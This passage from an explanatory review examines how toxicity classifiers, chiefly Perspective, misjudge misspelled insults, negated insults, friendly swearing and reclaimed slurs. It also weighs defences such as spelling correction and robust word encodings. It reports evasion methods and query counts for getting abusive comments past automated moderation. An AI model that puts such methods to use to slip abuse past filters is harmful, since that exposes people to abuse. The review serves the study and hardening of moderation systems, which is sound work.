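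Query limits do little to stop one person from getting a single comment past a scoring system. Some of the services in the 2024 audit allowed one query per second, so an attack that needs 21 queries would take 21 seconds. Services can also raise their limits on request, as Jigsaw did for Kahu and Ahuja, from 10 queries per second to 50.

Strict query limits may prevent more auditing than evasion. Rusert and colleagues could not use Perspective to sort their 13 million deleted tweets because of its query limits. At one query per second, the job would have taken about 150 days. One experiment in the 2024 audit took two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and Microsoft's service.

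Query limits do not help against an attacker who has a stand-in classifier. Gil and colleagues sent Perspective only their finished texts. Their success rate was lower than a search against Perspective might have achieved, but Jigsaw would have had no suspicious series of queries to notice.

A site could instead temporarily block a commenter after several rejected attempts. Unlike a query limit, this can target individual accounts, because the site can link each comment to an account, while requests to the scoring service usually identify only the site. But a block could also stop people who submit several versions because they are sincerely trying to be more civil, which Jigsaw wanted to encourage. A short block probably discourages impulsive people more than persistent ones, who can open another account or reuse a spelling that someone else has found.

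Sending doubtful comments to a moderator is slower but does not penalize people who reword their comments in good faith. *Lost in Moderation* describes a system in which software decides the clear cases and people review comments that score close to the threshold. In 2018, a site that blocked everything above 0.8 and reviewed everything between 0.5 and 0.8 would have blocked three of the nine phrases with the 2017 alterations, reviewed five and published one. It would have published all nine joined-up versions, which scored below 0.40. Human review helps with alterations that leave a score in the middle range, but the site needs another check for those that push it lower.

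### Updates without notice

The 2018 re-test was possible because Hosseini and colleagues had published their phrases and scores. The re-test could show that Perspective had changed, but not when or how. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce all of them.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how far the scores had drifted. In February 2023, they rescored about 99,000 sentence openings that other researchers had scored before September 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

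Drift of this size could easily mislead someone studying misspellings. If a misspelled insult scored 0.6 in 2020 and 0.4 in 2023, the service might have become worse at recognising the misspelling, or it might have started giving lower scores to everything. Researchers can distinguish the two only by also rescoring the correctly spelled insult in 2023. Gröndahl and colleagues scored both spellings at the same time in 2018, so their table is still informative.

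HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, used Perspective to measure how often each model produced toxic text. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs when the benchmark had been running for about six months. Of the 37 models, 13 got a different result and 24 changed rank. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers date every score, publish the texts they scored, and rescore older texts before comparing them with new ones. They also suggest including a fixed set of control texts in each benchmark and rescoring it regularly to detect changes in the service. For misspelling tests, a good control set would contain each insult in both its standard and altered spelling.

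Misspellings can also distort research that relies on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 83 of them, researchers compared it with other classifiers, and in 50 they used it to study online behaviour, such as incivility in political discussions. If people in one community disguise their insults more often than people in another, Perspective's scores may make that community look more polite. An unannounced update could then change the apparent difference between the two, even if nobody had changed how they wrote.

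According to the 2026 review, which cites work by Talas and Hutchings, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Jigsaw's documentation did not mention this limit. Some published scores for long comments may therefore reflect only their openings.

After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to score text with it again. Hartmann and colleagues have published about 5.9 million scores they collected in 2026, with the time of each query. Researchers will be able to use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective as it was in its last year. But none of the 77 datasets they scored consists of the altered texts from the experiments described above, so the archive cannot show whether the final version still missed them.

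Switching to another company's service might not make results easier to repeat. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name that always refers to the latest version, so the model can change without a change of name. They recommend models that researchers can download, because researchers can then keep testing an old version after its developer releases a newer one.

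## What the failures show about filtering by words

Perspective's low scores for misspelled insults suggest that it relied on recognising particular words. But misspellings alone aren't enough to confirm this. In "It's stuipd and wrong", nearly all the hostility is in one word, and a person who couldn't read that word would also find the comment milder. A better test keeps the strong word in its normal spelling and changes what the sentence says. Researchers tested Perspective this way by adding "not" before insults in 2017 and a swear word to harmless remarks in 2018.

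### An argument from pairs of sentences

Together with the misspellings, these tests make up an argument with three premises:

1. Misspelling an insult leaves the meaning the same, but the score falls sharply.
2. Adding "not" in front of an insult reverses the meaning, but the score barely moves.
3. Adding a swear word to a friendly remark leaves it friendly, but the score rises sharply.

If all three are true, the score followed particular words more closely than it followed what the sentence said.

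Hosseini and colleagues provided the evidence for the first two premises, using the same nine phrases for both. These are the negated versions.

| Phrase with "not" added | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "[...] If you think differently you're not an idiot" | 84% | 73% |
| "They're not stupid, it's getting warmer, we should enjoy it while it lasts" | 86% | 74% |
| "They are not liberal idiots who are uneducated." | 90% | 83% |
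| "not idiots. not backward thinking people. not nationalists. accepting facts. not susceptible to lies." | 80% | 74% |
| "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" | 91% | 84% |
| "It's not stupid and wrong" | 89% | 83% |
| "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots" | 90% | 81% |
| "Anyone who voted for Trump is not a moron" | 80% | 65% |
| "Will not screw you trump supporters" | 79% | 68% |

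On average, adding "not" lowered the score by 9 percentage points, while misspelling the insults lowered it by 72. If the score reflected meaning, adding "not" should have lowered it far more than misspelling did. Four of the negated phrases still scored above 80%.

In the toy model, "not" has a weight of 0, like most words, so "You are not an idiot" scores 0.88, the same as "You are an idiot". A weight of −4 would cancel out "idiot" and lower the score to 0.12, but it would do the same for "You are an idiot and not funny". A model that only adds up the weights of single words cannot make "not" reverse only the word it applies to.

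For the third premise, Gröndahl and colleagues put a common English swear word into five sentences that were not hateful:

- "You are great" went from 0.03 to 0.82.
- "I love you" went from 0.02 to 0.77.
- "Food is amazing" went from 0.02 to 0.68.
- "I am so tired" went from 0.06 to 0.85, with the swear word in place of "so".
- "Oh damn!" went from 0.64 to 0.96, with a stronger swear word in place of "damn".

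### How well the premises hold up

The claim about misspellings is secure for February 2017 and weaker for later versions, which gave several of the same altered phrases high scores.

One problem with the claim about "not" is that it doesn't clearly reverse some of the nine phrases. "It's not stupid and wrong" could mean that something is wrong but not stupid. "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" leaves "no class" in place, and people who are "not liberal idiots" might be idiots of some other kind. A small drop in score may be about right for these. But "If they voted for Hilary they are not idiots" defends the people it mentions, and it scored 81%. Hosseini and colleagues didn't ask anyone to rate the negated phrases, so there is no human figure to compare with that score, but it would be very surprising if four in five readers found the sentence toxic.

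Whether the swearing examples count as failures depends on what "toxic" means. Jigsaw defines it by whether a comment would make people leave the discussion, and some people do leave because of swearing. It may therefore be fair for a swear word to raise the score, and Gröndahl and colleagues accept that whether toxicity should include all offensive language is subjective. The size of the increase is harder to defend, because a score of 0.82 for "You are great" with a swear word added for enthusiasm implies that about eight in ten readers would object to it.

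Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, compared Perspective's toxicity scores with human ones on 250 short comments they wrote in ten categories. One category was harmless remarks likely to get a high score, such as "It's so freaking crazy that he surfed a 40-foot wave." Perspective's scores for that category averaged 80.9%, while people's averaged 5.4%. Perspective rated all 18 harmless comments with swear words as toxic.

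The raters were the three researchers, who believe that detecting swear words and detecting toxicity should be separate tasks. Raters who dislike swearing would have given higher scores. The researchers also tested many of their comments on Perspective while writing them, so the set over-represents Perspective's mistakes. I would put little weight on the exact size of the gap, but a different panel probably wouldn't close a gap that wide.

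The examples also come from different versions of Perspective. Hosseini and colleagues tested misspelling and negation on the launch version, while the swearing examples date from 2018. Nobody showed all three effects in the same version. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras and colleagues tested the byte-level model that Jigsaw introduced in 2022. Their results suggest that the effect of swear words persisted after a complete change in how the system processed text.

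### Negation on a larger scale

Nine phrases and five sentences, all chosen by hand, are a small basis for a general claim. Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026), in *Not-in-Perspective*, tested negation on 800 comments:

1. They took comments from a public and a private test set that Jigsaw had released.
2. In each comment they picked out offensive words, using a profanity filter and Perspective's own scores to find the words that contributed most.
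3. They inserted "not" in front of each of those words, using software that labels parts of speech to guide the placement.
4. They scored the resulting 382 public and 418 private comments, and counted Perspective as correct if the score was below 0.5.

Perspective was correct for 0.3% of the comments in each set, or about one comment in each.

Some of the 800 high scores must have been correct, though the share is unknown. The method depends on "not" making every comment harmless, and Alexiou and Mertoguno report no check of this with human readers. They mention a comment in which they negated two words but many other highly toxic words remained, so a high score for it was correct. Inserting "not" before a swear word can also produce a sentence that makes little sense and still sounds hostile.

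The measurements may also be several years older than the paper, since the access dates in its reference list are from April 2022. Alexiou and Mertoguno also rescored the nine phrases from 2017, and all of them still scored above 0.8 without "not". Adding "not" lowered the first phrase's score from 0.952 to 0.8, similar to its drop from 84% to 73% in 2017. One of the two neural networks they trained for comparison scored the negated phrase higher than the original, at 0.75 against 0.66.

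They also proposed a repair that splits a comment into segments, scores each one, replaces the score *s* of a negated insult with 1 − *s*, and averages the results, weighted by the number of words in each segment. In the first phrase, the segment "not an idiot" scored 0.932, which the repair changed to 0.068, and the whole comment scored 0.107. Averaging the segments without reversing any score gave 0.198. Most of the improvement on this phrase therefore came from averaging one high score over a long comment, which would also lower the scores of some real insults.

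On the two test sets, this version of the repair got 82% and 87% of the comments right. But those sets contain only negated comments, so a program that scored every comment 0 would have got 100%. The figures don't show whether the repaired system still catches comments that really do call someone an idiot.

### A test with checked labels

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is an older, better-controlled test. The researchers wrote thousands of short sentences, each meant to be clearly hateful or clearly not, and made every harmless sentence a close contrast to a hateful one. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence, along with others built from the same template, which left 3,728 sentences.

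They ran these through Perspective in December 2020, using its "identity attack" score instead of the toxicity score because it was closer to their definition of hate speech. They counted anything that scored above 50% as hateful.

| Kind of sentence | Correct answer | Share Perspective got right |
|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with swear words | hateful | 100% |
| Harmless swearing | not hateful | 98.0% |
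| Neutral statements that name a group | not hateful | 84.1% |
| Hate with altered spelling or spacing (five kinds) | hateful | 68.2% to 88.7% |
| Positive statements that name a group | not hateful | 54.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | not hateful | 28.4% |
| Objections that refer to hate without quoting it | not hateful | 18.4% |
| Objections that quote hate | not hateful | 15.6% |
| Negated hate, such as saying that no member of a group deserves to die | not hateful | 3.8% |

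The last row supports the 2017 finding with 133 sentences whose labels people had checked. It also shows that negation was a problem for a second kind of score in a later version of the system.

Two classifiers built on BERT, which takes word order into account, also did poorly, getting only 12.8% and 12.0% of the negated sentences right. Another commercial service, SiftNinja, got 96.2%, but only because it labelled nearly everything as harmless, and it caught just 9% of the hateful sentences in the whole set. A high score on harmless sentences therefore means little without the matching score for hateful ones, which the 2026 study does not include.

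### Three conclusions of different strength

These results could be taken to support any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- Perspective's vocabulary was incomplete.
- It leaned too heavily on single words.
- It did not grasp meaning.

The misspellings are good evidence of an incomplete vocabulary, but of nothing more. A system could use context very well and still miss an insult in a spelling it was not trained on, just as a fluent speaker can miss an insult in unfamiliar slang. The byte-level version could miss an insult in the same way if it had not learned to connect the spelling with the standard word.

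A gap in the vocabulary can't explain the failures on negated sentences or friendly swearing, because every word in them has its usual spelling. These failures are evidence that the system relied too heavily on single words. Some reliance is reasonable, since a comment with "idiot" in it usually is an insult, but it becomes too heavy when the word outweighs a plain signal elsewhere in the sentence, such as "not". The results for reclaimed slurs are further evidence. Perspective got most of the sentences right for two of the five slurs and none right for the other three, so the result depended largely on which slur appeared and much less on how the writer used it.

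Context affected Perspective's scores, so the claim that it "did not grasp meaning" goes further than the evidence, at least if it means that context had no effect. The identity-attack score separated hateful swearing from harmless swearing almost perfectly. Harmless swearing may therefore have raised the toxicity score so much in the other studies more because of what Jigsaw's raters had counted as toxic than because the system could not tell the two kinds apart. Perspective also passed most neutral statements that named a group, and on its launch page it had sorted three comments containing "stupid" into three different levels of toxicity.

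Tests from outside also can't reveal why a system fails. Röttger and colleagues say that theirs give only indirect insight, because a poor result can come from gaps in the training data or from a limit in the design. Their two BERT classifiers had the same design but different training data, and they correctly classified 20.6% and 58.7% of neutral statements that named a group, so at least some of these failures come from the training data. The evidence shows that Perspective often failed to use certain signals, including negation, quotation and signs that a speaker was reclaiming a word, but it doesn't establish a general failure to grasp meaning.

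The difference between the first two conclusions matters in practice because fixing the vocabulary doesn't fix the reliance on single words. Suppose the developers of the toy model add "idiiot" to its vocabulary with the same weight as "idiot". "You are an idiiot" now correctly scores 0.88, but so does "You are not an idiiot", which scored 0.13 when "idiiot" was an unknown word with a weight of +0.1. The update catches more insults but also extends the model's mistake with negation to the new spelling. Similarly, in December 2020 Perspective caught between two thirds and nine tenths of the hateful sentences with altered spelling, but still flagged nearly every sentence that negated a hateful statement.

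### Why nobody can finish a list of spellings

A site could try to fill the gaps by listing every altered spelling of every insult. Suppose that each letter of "idiot" has two plausible stand-ins. Each of the five positions can then hold any of three characters, which gives 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 strings. One of these is the correct spelling, so the list needs 242 more entries for this word. In general, a word of *n* letters with *k* alternatives for each letter has

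(*k* + 1)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1

altered forms. "Stupid", with one more letter, has 728. If the writer can also put a dot in any of the four gaps in "idiot", the 243 strings become 243 × 2<sup>4</sup> = 3,888, before anyone has doubled, dropped or swapped a letter.

A computer can search millions of entries quickly, and a site doesn't even need to write them all out, because one pattern ("this letter or either of its two stand-ins, then the next") matches all 243 strings at once. But someone has to think of the stand-ins first. A pattern with two stand-ins per letter misses any others, and the writer needs only one spelling that the site has not foreseen.

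Longer lists also flag ordinary words. If a site lists "dumb" and "garbage" with every form missing one letter, it will flag "dub" and "garage". The more kinds of alteration a list covers, the more often this happens. Correcting spellings before scoring carries a similar risk.

In practice, people use only some of the possible spellings. For the five offensive words that Le and colleagues checked on Reddit, their collection held about 53 widely used spellings per word. A list of these would be useful, but it would go out of date because people change their spellings in response, as Instagram's users did when it blocked certain tags. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues likewise wrote that training a model on every variant of every word did not seem practical.

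### Harmless uses of a listed word

A complete word list would still make the opposite mistake of flagging harmless comments, because it would flag every comment containing a listed word, including "You are not an idiot", a complaint about having been called an idiot, and two friends teasing each other. If the list included the swear words in *HateCheck*, it would get all of the harmless swearing there wrong, while Perspective got 98% of it right. A learned classifier makes fewer of these errors than a list, but it still makes many.

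People who object to abuse are especially likely to repeat it. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that work on online hate, and several raised this problem. One described people who quote a hateful remark to call out its author and then have their own comment flagged by the moderation system. A site that removes such replies may still leave the original abuse up, for example because its spelling was altered.

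When filters flag reclaimed slurs, they penalize the people the slurs were meant to hurt. Chance and Chang compared systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the affected community. Most labellers judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of the posts. WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged all of these as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, which may partly explain the result, but Perspective was also among the weakest systems in the comparison. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, both after the researchers added definitions to their instructions.

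Filters can also treat the names of groups like listed words. In their 2024 audit of five commercial services, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a score and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In the most extreme result, Google's Natural Language API flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Since 200 of the texts were harmless, it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. A site with such a filter may hold a person's comments only because that person wrote about their own religion or ethnicity.

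The rate of wrong flags also varies widely by type of text. Perspective flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts in HateXplain, which consists of short, explicit posts, and 21.8% in a collection of posts with social stereotypes, but only 1.2% in ToxiGen, where strong words are rare. This is roughly what one would expect from a system that reacts to strong words, though some of the gap may come from the collections' different definitions of hate. Either way, a site can't expect the error rate from one collection to hold for its own comments.

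### What a word list is still good for

Word lists are still useful despite these failures. They cost almost nothing to run, and unlike with a learned classifier, a moderator can see exactly which word caused a flag and quickly remove it from the list if it causes too many mistakes.

Lists also resist the trick of adding friendly words to an insult, because they only check whether a listed word is present. The trick works on classifiers because they weigh everything in a comment. Gröndahl and colleagues argue that this approach is wrong in principle, since abuse makes a comment abusive whatever else it contains. They therefore suggest reconsidering keyword methods, though they note that earlier studies found such lists weaker than classifiers when used alone.

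The suggestion to use a word list conflicts somewhat with the suggestion that future systems try ignoring individual swear words to avoid flagging harmless swearing. Both could work if the list contains only words that are rarely friendly, but it would then leave out most swearing and catch less.

The harm a word list does depends mostly on what happens after a match. Suppose a site gets 10,000 comments a day, 300 of them contain a listed word, and 200 of those are abusive. If the site deletes every match, it removes 100 harmless comments a day, many of which may quote abuse or use a reclaimed word. If it sends the matches to a moderator, someone has to read 300 comments instead of 10,000, and the 100 harmless ones appear after a delay.

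The site also has to decide what to do with the other 9,700 comments, which may include misspelled insults and insults that use no offensive word. A listed word can justify a closer look at a comment, but the absence of one is a poor reason to publish a comment unchecked. The remaining comments still need a classifier, reports from readers, or both.

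## Restoring the intended spelling before scoring

A site can use normalisation without changing its classifier: software turns altered spellings back into standard ones before the classifier scores the text. In the toy model, changing "You are an idiiot" to "You are an idiot" raises the score from 0.13 to 0.88. But if the software also changes "That is an idiom" to "That is an idiot", a harmless comment scores 0.88 too.

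### Finding and replacing a word

Most methods follow four steps:

1. Find a suspicious string, usually one that is missing from a dictionary.
2. List the words it could be an altered form of.
3. Choose one of them, or leave the string alone.
4. Put the chosen word into the comment and score the corrected text.

A cruder rule skips the dictionary and treats anything within one edit of "idiot" as "idiot". This catches "idiiot", which has one extra letter, but also "idiom", which has one different letter. No edit limit can separate the two, because both are one edit away. A dictionary check can separate them, because only "idiom" is in the dictionary, but it misses altered words that happen to be other words, such as "dub" for "dumb".

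Some strings remain ambiguous even with a dictionary. "Idio" could be "idiot" or "idiom" with the last letter missing, so the software needs the rest of the sentence to decide. One way to combine the evidence is Bayes' rule:

P(word | string, context) ∝ P(word | context) × P(string | word)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the word at that point in the sentence. The second is the probability that someone who meant that word would write that string. Suppose the string is "idio", and people drop the last letter of "idiot" and "idiom" equally often. If "idiot" has a probability of 2% after "You are an" and "idiom" has 0.01%, then "idiot" is 200 times as likely to be the intended word. After "'Break a leg' is an", "idiom" would be more likely.

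### A filter for known insults

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, tested normalisation with Perspective. They took the 24 sample comments from Perspective's website that had scored above 60% and used a program to make 1,000 altered versions of each at two levels of alteration, labelled 50% and 99%. The program replaced letters in the insulting words with similar-looking symbols, inserted separators or repeated letters. A filter then searched each comment for approximate matches to a list of toxic terms, rewrote any matches in standard spelling and sent the comment to Perspective.

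| Result | 50% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|
| Comments whose altered versions averaged below 0.5 | 18 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Comments whose average came within 0.03 of the original score after filtering | 21 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Largest remaining drop in an average score | 0.15 | 0.26 |

After filtering, every comment's average score was high enough for a site with a threshold of 0.7 to catch it. These are averages over 1,000 versions, so some individual versions may still have scored lower.

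But the test was easy for the filter. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano built its list by scoring each word in the same 24 comments and keeping the words above 50%, so the test included no insults missing from the list. The program that altered the comments followed the same scheme as the filter's matching method, which Rojas-Galeano had published earlier. Neither handled swapped letters, which the paper leaves for future work, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filter could restore "stuipd" from the 2017 table.

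All 24 comments were toxic, so the experiment also doesn't measure how often the filter would turn a harmless word into an insult. It shows that correction works well when a site's operators already know which words people will alter and how.

Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano also tried to reduce the high scores of negated insults by deleting the negated words. "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 86%, which fell to 25% when "NOT idiots" was deleted. Most of the 24 negated comments fell below 50%. Deleting the words lowers the score but doesn't improve how the classifier handles negation, and it depends on another list drawn from the same comments.

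### An ordinary spell-checker

A general spell-checker does not need a list of insults. Gröndahl and colleagues ran Python's freely available Autocorrect library on the texts in which their program had swapped letters. The table gives F1 scores on the hateful class and the share of the lost score that the spell-checker recovered.

| Classifier and training data | Unaltered | Typos | Typos, then spell-checker | Loss recovered |
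|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 53% |
| Character multilayer perceptron, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 65% |
| Word CNN+GRU, tweets A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Word CNN+GRU, tweets B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 84% |
| Word CNN+GRU, tweets C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 43% |
| Word LSTM, tweets B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 90% |
| Word logistic regression, tweets A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 35% |

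The spell-checker helped every classifier, even though the typos were designed partly to avoid automatic correction. How much it helped seems to depend on the texts. Both classifiers tested on collection B recovered most of their loss, while the same kind of network recovered less than half on collections A and C. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps A and C contain more slang or hashtags that the spell-checker's dictionary lacked. The paper also doesn't report how the classifiers did on unaltered text after spell-checking, so it is unclear how much wrong corrections hurt their performance.

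Spaces can be easier to handle, because the software does not have to work out where they belong. Gröndahl and colleagues trained the two character-based classifiers on text without spaces and removed the spaces from every comment before scoring it. Adding or removing spaces then had no effect. The classifiers' F1 scores were 0.74 and 0.72, compared with 0.75 for the ordinary versions on unaltered text. This method doesn't work for word-based classifiers, which need spaces to find the words.

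### Letting the sentence decide

Autocorrect may choose a common word that makes no sense in the sentence. Gong, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction*, used the surrounding words to choose between possible corrections. Their program flags any string missing from a vocabulary of words found more than 100 times in English Wikipedia. It lists the words the fewest edits away, then picks the one that best fits the context.

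To measure fit, the program uses word vectors, which are rows of numbers like those in GloVe. It tries to rebuild a candidate's vector *v<sub>c</sub>* from the vectors *v<sub>i</sub>* of the neighbouring words, choosing whatever weights *a<sub>i</sub>* bring it closest:

distance = min ‖Σ *a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>* − *v<sub>c</sub>*‖² / ‖*v<sub>c</sub>*‖

A small distance means the candidate fits the words around it. The program repeats the calculation with one, two, three and four words on each side and gives the narrower windows more weight, because the closest words are usually the most useful for identifying the missing one.

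The misspelling "ahte" in "anti American ahte groups" is one edit away from both "ate" and "hate". The spell-checker Ekphrasis changed it to "ate", while the program by Gong and colleagues changed it to "hate".

They tested the program on 2,380 comments that Perspective had scored above 0.5. In each comment they altered the word that contributed most to the score, by at most two edits. The average score in the lowest of five bands fell from 0.55 to 0.33. Correction by their program brought the scores closer to the originals than any of three existing spell-checkers did, and it restored more of the altered words:

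| Corrector | Altered words restored correctly |
|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues' program | 84.0% |
| Ekphrasis | 71.3% |
| PyEnchant | 47.6% |
| A checker based on Google search | 32.3% |

The comparison somewhat favours the new program, because Gong and colleagues adjusted its word vectors to text from the same collection and altered only words that occurred at least 100 times there. Rare insults would probably be harder to restore.

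Some corrected comments scored higher than the originals because the program also corrected insults that the commenters themselves had misspelled. This suggests that correction can catch abuse that Perspective underrated even before anyone altered the text for the experiment.

The gain was much smaller on real misspellings. The researchers ran the program on 571 tweets with spelling errors before a different classifier sorted them into racist, sexist or neither. Average F1 over the three classes rose from 0.727 to 0.737. It rose from 0.623 to 0.660 for racist tweets but fell slightly for sexist ones, from 0.701 to 0.692. One likely reason for the small overall gain is that most misspellings in real tweets do not hide the word that makes the tweet abusive.

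### Training software to recognise misspelled words

Pruthi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the correct word for each string in a sentence, and placed it in front of the classifier. The network receives each string as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Stupid" and "stuipd" therefore look identical to it, since both start with "s", end with "d" and have one each of "t", "u", "p" and "i" in between. An added or missing letter changes the count, so the network has to infer the word from the other letters and the rest of the sentence.

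The researchers trained the network by altering words in film reviews and having it reconstruct the originals. Its vocabulary was only 10,000 words, so they compared three ways of handling a string it could not identify. The table gives results for BERT classifying film reviews. Without a recogniser, BERT's accuracy after the worst single edit was 45.8%.

| Treatment of an unidentified string | Words wrongly recognised | Sensitivity | BERT's accuracy after the worst single edit |
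|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Try a second network that knows 78,000 words | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replace it with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

Replacing unidentified strings with "a" protected BERT best even though it got the most words wrong. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by what they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = number of different inputs the classifier receives / number of altered versions tried

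If 100 altered versions of a sentence reach the classifier as 11 different inputs, the attacker has 11 chances to find a harmful one. Leaving unidentified strings unchanged gives the attacker about 30 chances.

This choice suits film reviews better than toxicity scoring. When the recogniser replaces an unidentifiable insult with "a", the insult disappears, which is what the commenter wanted. In the toy model, "You are an a" scores 0.12. A site could instead send comments with unidentified strings to a moderator, but many of those strings would be names.

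### One code for similar words

The protection weakened when attackers could alter more words. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) allowed one edit to every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed in place. Even the short sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions under this rule. BERT with the recogniser by Pruthi and colleagues averaged 35.3% accuracy over six language tasks after a limited search for versions that caused errors. Each wrong guess by the recogniser gives the classifier a wrong word, and an attacker can look for a combination of wrong guesses that changes the result.

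Jones and colleagues avoided guessing which word a writer meant by grouping words that could be confused when misspelled and giving the classifier only a code for the group. For example, "aut" could be "at" with an added letter or "aunt" with a missing one. If "at" and "aunt" share a code, the classifier receives the same input for either word.

Large groups resist misspellings but erase differences between words. The researchers therefore chose the groups by balancing two quantities:

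γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

Fidelity is higher when common words have separate codes, and stability is higher when a word's misspellings keep its code. With γ = 1, every word has its own code. With γ = 0, words share a code if they are linked by a shared possible misspelling, either directly or through a chain of other words. Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3.

| System | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
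|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with word recognition | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with group codes | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The 71.3% is the share of sentences for which the system gets every permitted version right. Checking every version is feasible because the versions of a sentence usually reduce to a handful of codes. The attack figures for the other two systems cover only the versions that a limited search tried, so their true accuracy is probably even lower.

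The codes lower accuracy on ordinary text by about 10 points. In toxicity scoring, part of that loss would come from confusing insults with harmless words. Dropping the "m" from "dumb" gives "dub", so the two words might share a code, and a remark about a film's English dub would then look like an insult.

The guarantee also covers only the permitted edits. It applies to "idiiot" and "stuipd" but not to "st.upid", because an inserted character has to be a letter. None of the six tasks involved toxicity, so it is unknown how much accuracy a moderation system would lose.

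### Rules and language models in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use simple replacement rules. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026), a system for detecting toxicity in game chat, turns certain numbers and symbols back into letters before it calculates how strongly each word indicates toxicity. Such a rule can also damage actual numbers, so *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) protects numbers, web addresses and email addresses from correction.

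*Baszta* is a Polish classifier with five categories, including hate and vulgarity. Its developers tested their rules on 520 harmful prompts of the kind people send to chatbots. The classifier's average F1 over the five categories was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts.

| Alteration | F1 without correction | F1 with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 |
| Numbers for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 |
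| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 |
| Repeated characters | 0.296 | 0.476 |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Several kinds combined | 0.343 | 0.426 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 |

The rules recovered about three quarters of the average loss, and the alterations then changed 3.0% of category decisions, down from 8.7%. The developers did not restore accents, because the classifier worked well without them and software often can't determine where they belonged.

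Górski and colleagues call the test a "partly closed loop" because their rules reverse alterations they had made. The 2018 filter had the same problem. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the figures again do not measure damage to harmless text.

Developers also have to decide whether to correct the training text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, reports that correction helped when applied only to the text being checked. Correcting the training text as well removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from. The same approach might help a toxicity classifier, since the correction rules will miss some alterations and the classifier will have to recognise those itself.

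Language models can use much more context than a spell-checker. One method hides some of the words in a text and has a language model fill the gaps. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that this made classifiers of news and reviews more accurate on altered text, including text with small spelling changes. With insults, though, hiding the altered word also removes the best evidence of the intended word, because "You are an" could continue with "idiot", "angel" or "inspiration".

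*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a related problem with software that restores altered requests to chatbots. Harmful requests are usually missing from the software's training data, so it may restore one as something more benign. In Bayes' rule, P(word | context) is too low for the harmful words. A corrector trained only on polite text could make the same mistake with insults, such as by turning "stupd" into "stud" instead of "stupid", when both are one edit away.

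Models do better when their input includes the altered word. Fillies and colleagues asked seven language models to reconstruct words that had been respelled. As the number of altered words increased, only one model got significantly worse when the new spellings were non-words, but all seven did when they were other known words. A known word gives little sign that it needs correcting, so even a good language model can leave it unchanged.

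These results come from English. For Korean, Lee and colleagues made restoring altered sentences a test task for language models.

### Wrong corrections

Names are an obvious source of mistakes. Pruthi and colleagues also tested their recogniser on 200 pairs of sentences, where BERT had to judge whether the sentences in each pair meant the same thing. When the recogniser replaced words it couldn't identify with "a", BERT's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser changed correctly spelled names. In a comment section, these mistakes would mostly affect people whose names are rare in the corrector's training text.

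Slang and abbreviations cause similar errors. Gong and colleagues added frequent words from the training tweets to their vocabulary so that the program would leave "lol" and "tmr" (tomorrow) alone. It still changed "nsw", probably short for New South Wales, to "new". Such a list goes out of date, because the program can mistake new slang for misspellings until someone adds it. Correctors may also wrongly change dialect spellings such as the Scots "didnae", but none of these studies measured how often this happens.

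Correction can also remove an insult. Software that ignores capitals turns "democRATs", a spelling from real comments, into the neutral "democrats". Abusaqer et al. (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, argue for light cleaning because unusual punctuation and capitals often carry meaning on social media.

Because most unknown words are harmless, even a low rate of wrong corrections can produce more false insults than real ones. Suppose a site's comments contain 5,000 unknown words a day, of which 100 are altered insults. A corrector that restores 84% of the insults finds 84. If it also turns 2% of the other 4,900 words into insults, it creates 98 false ones.

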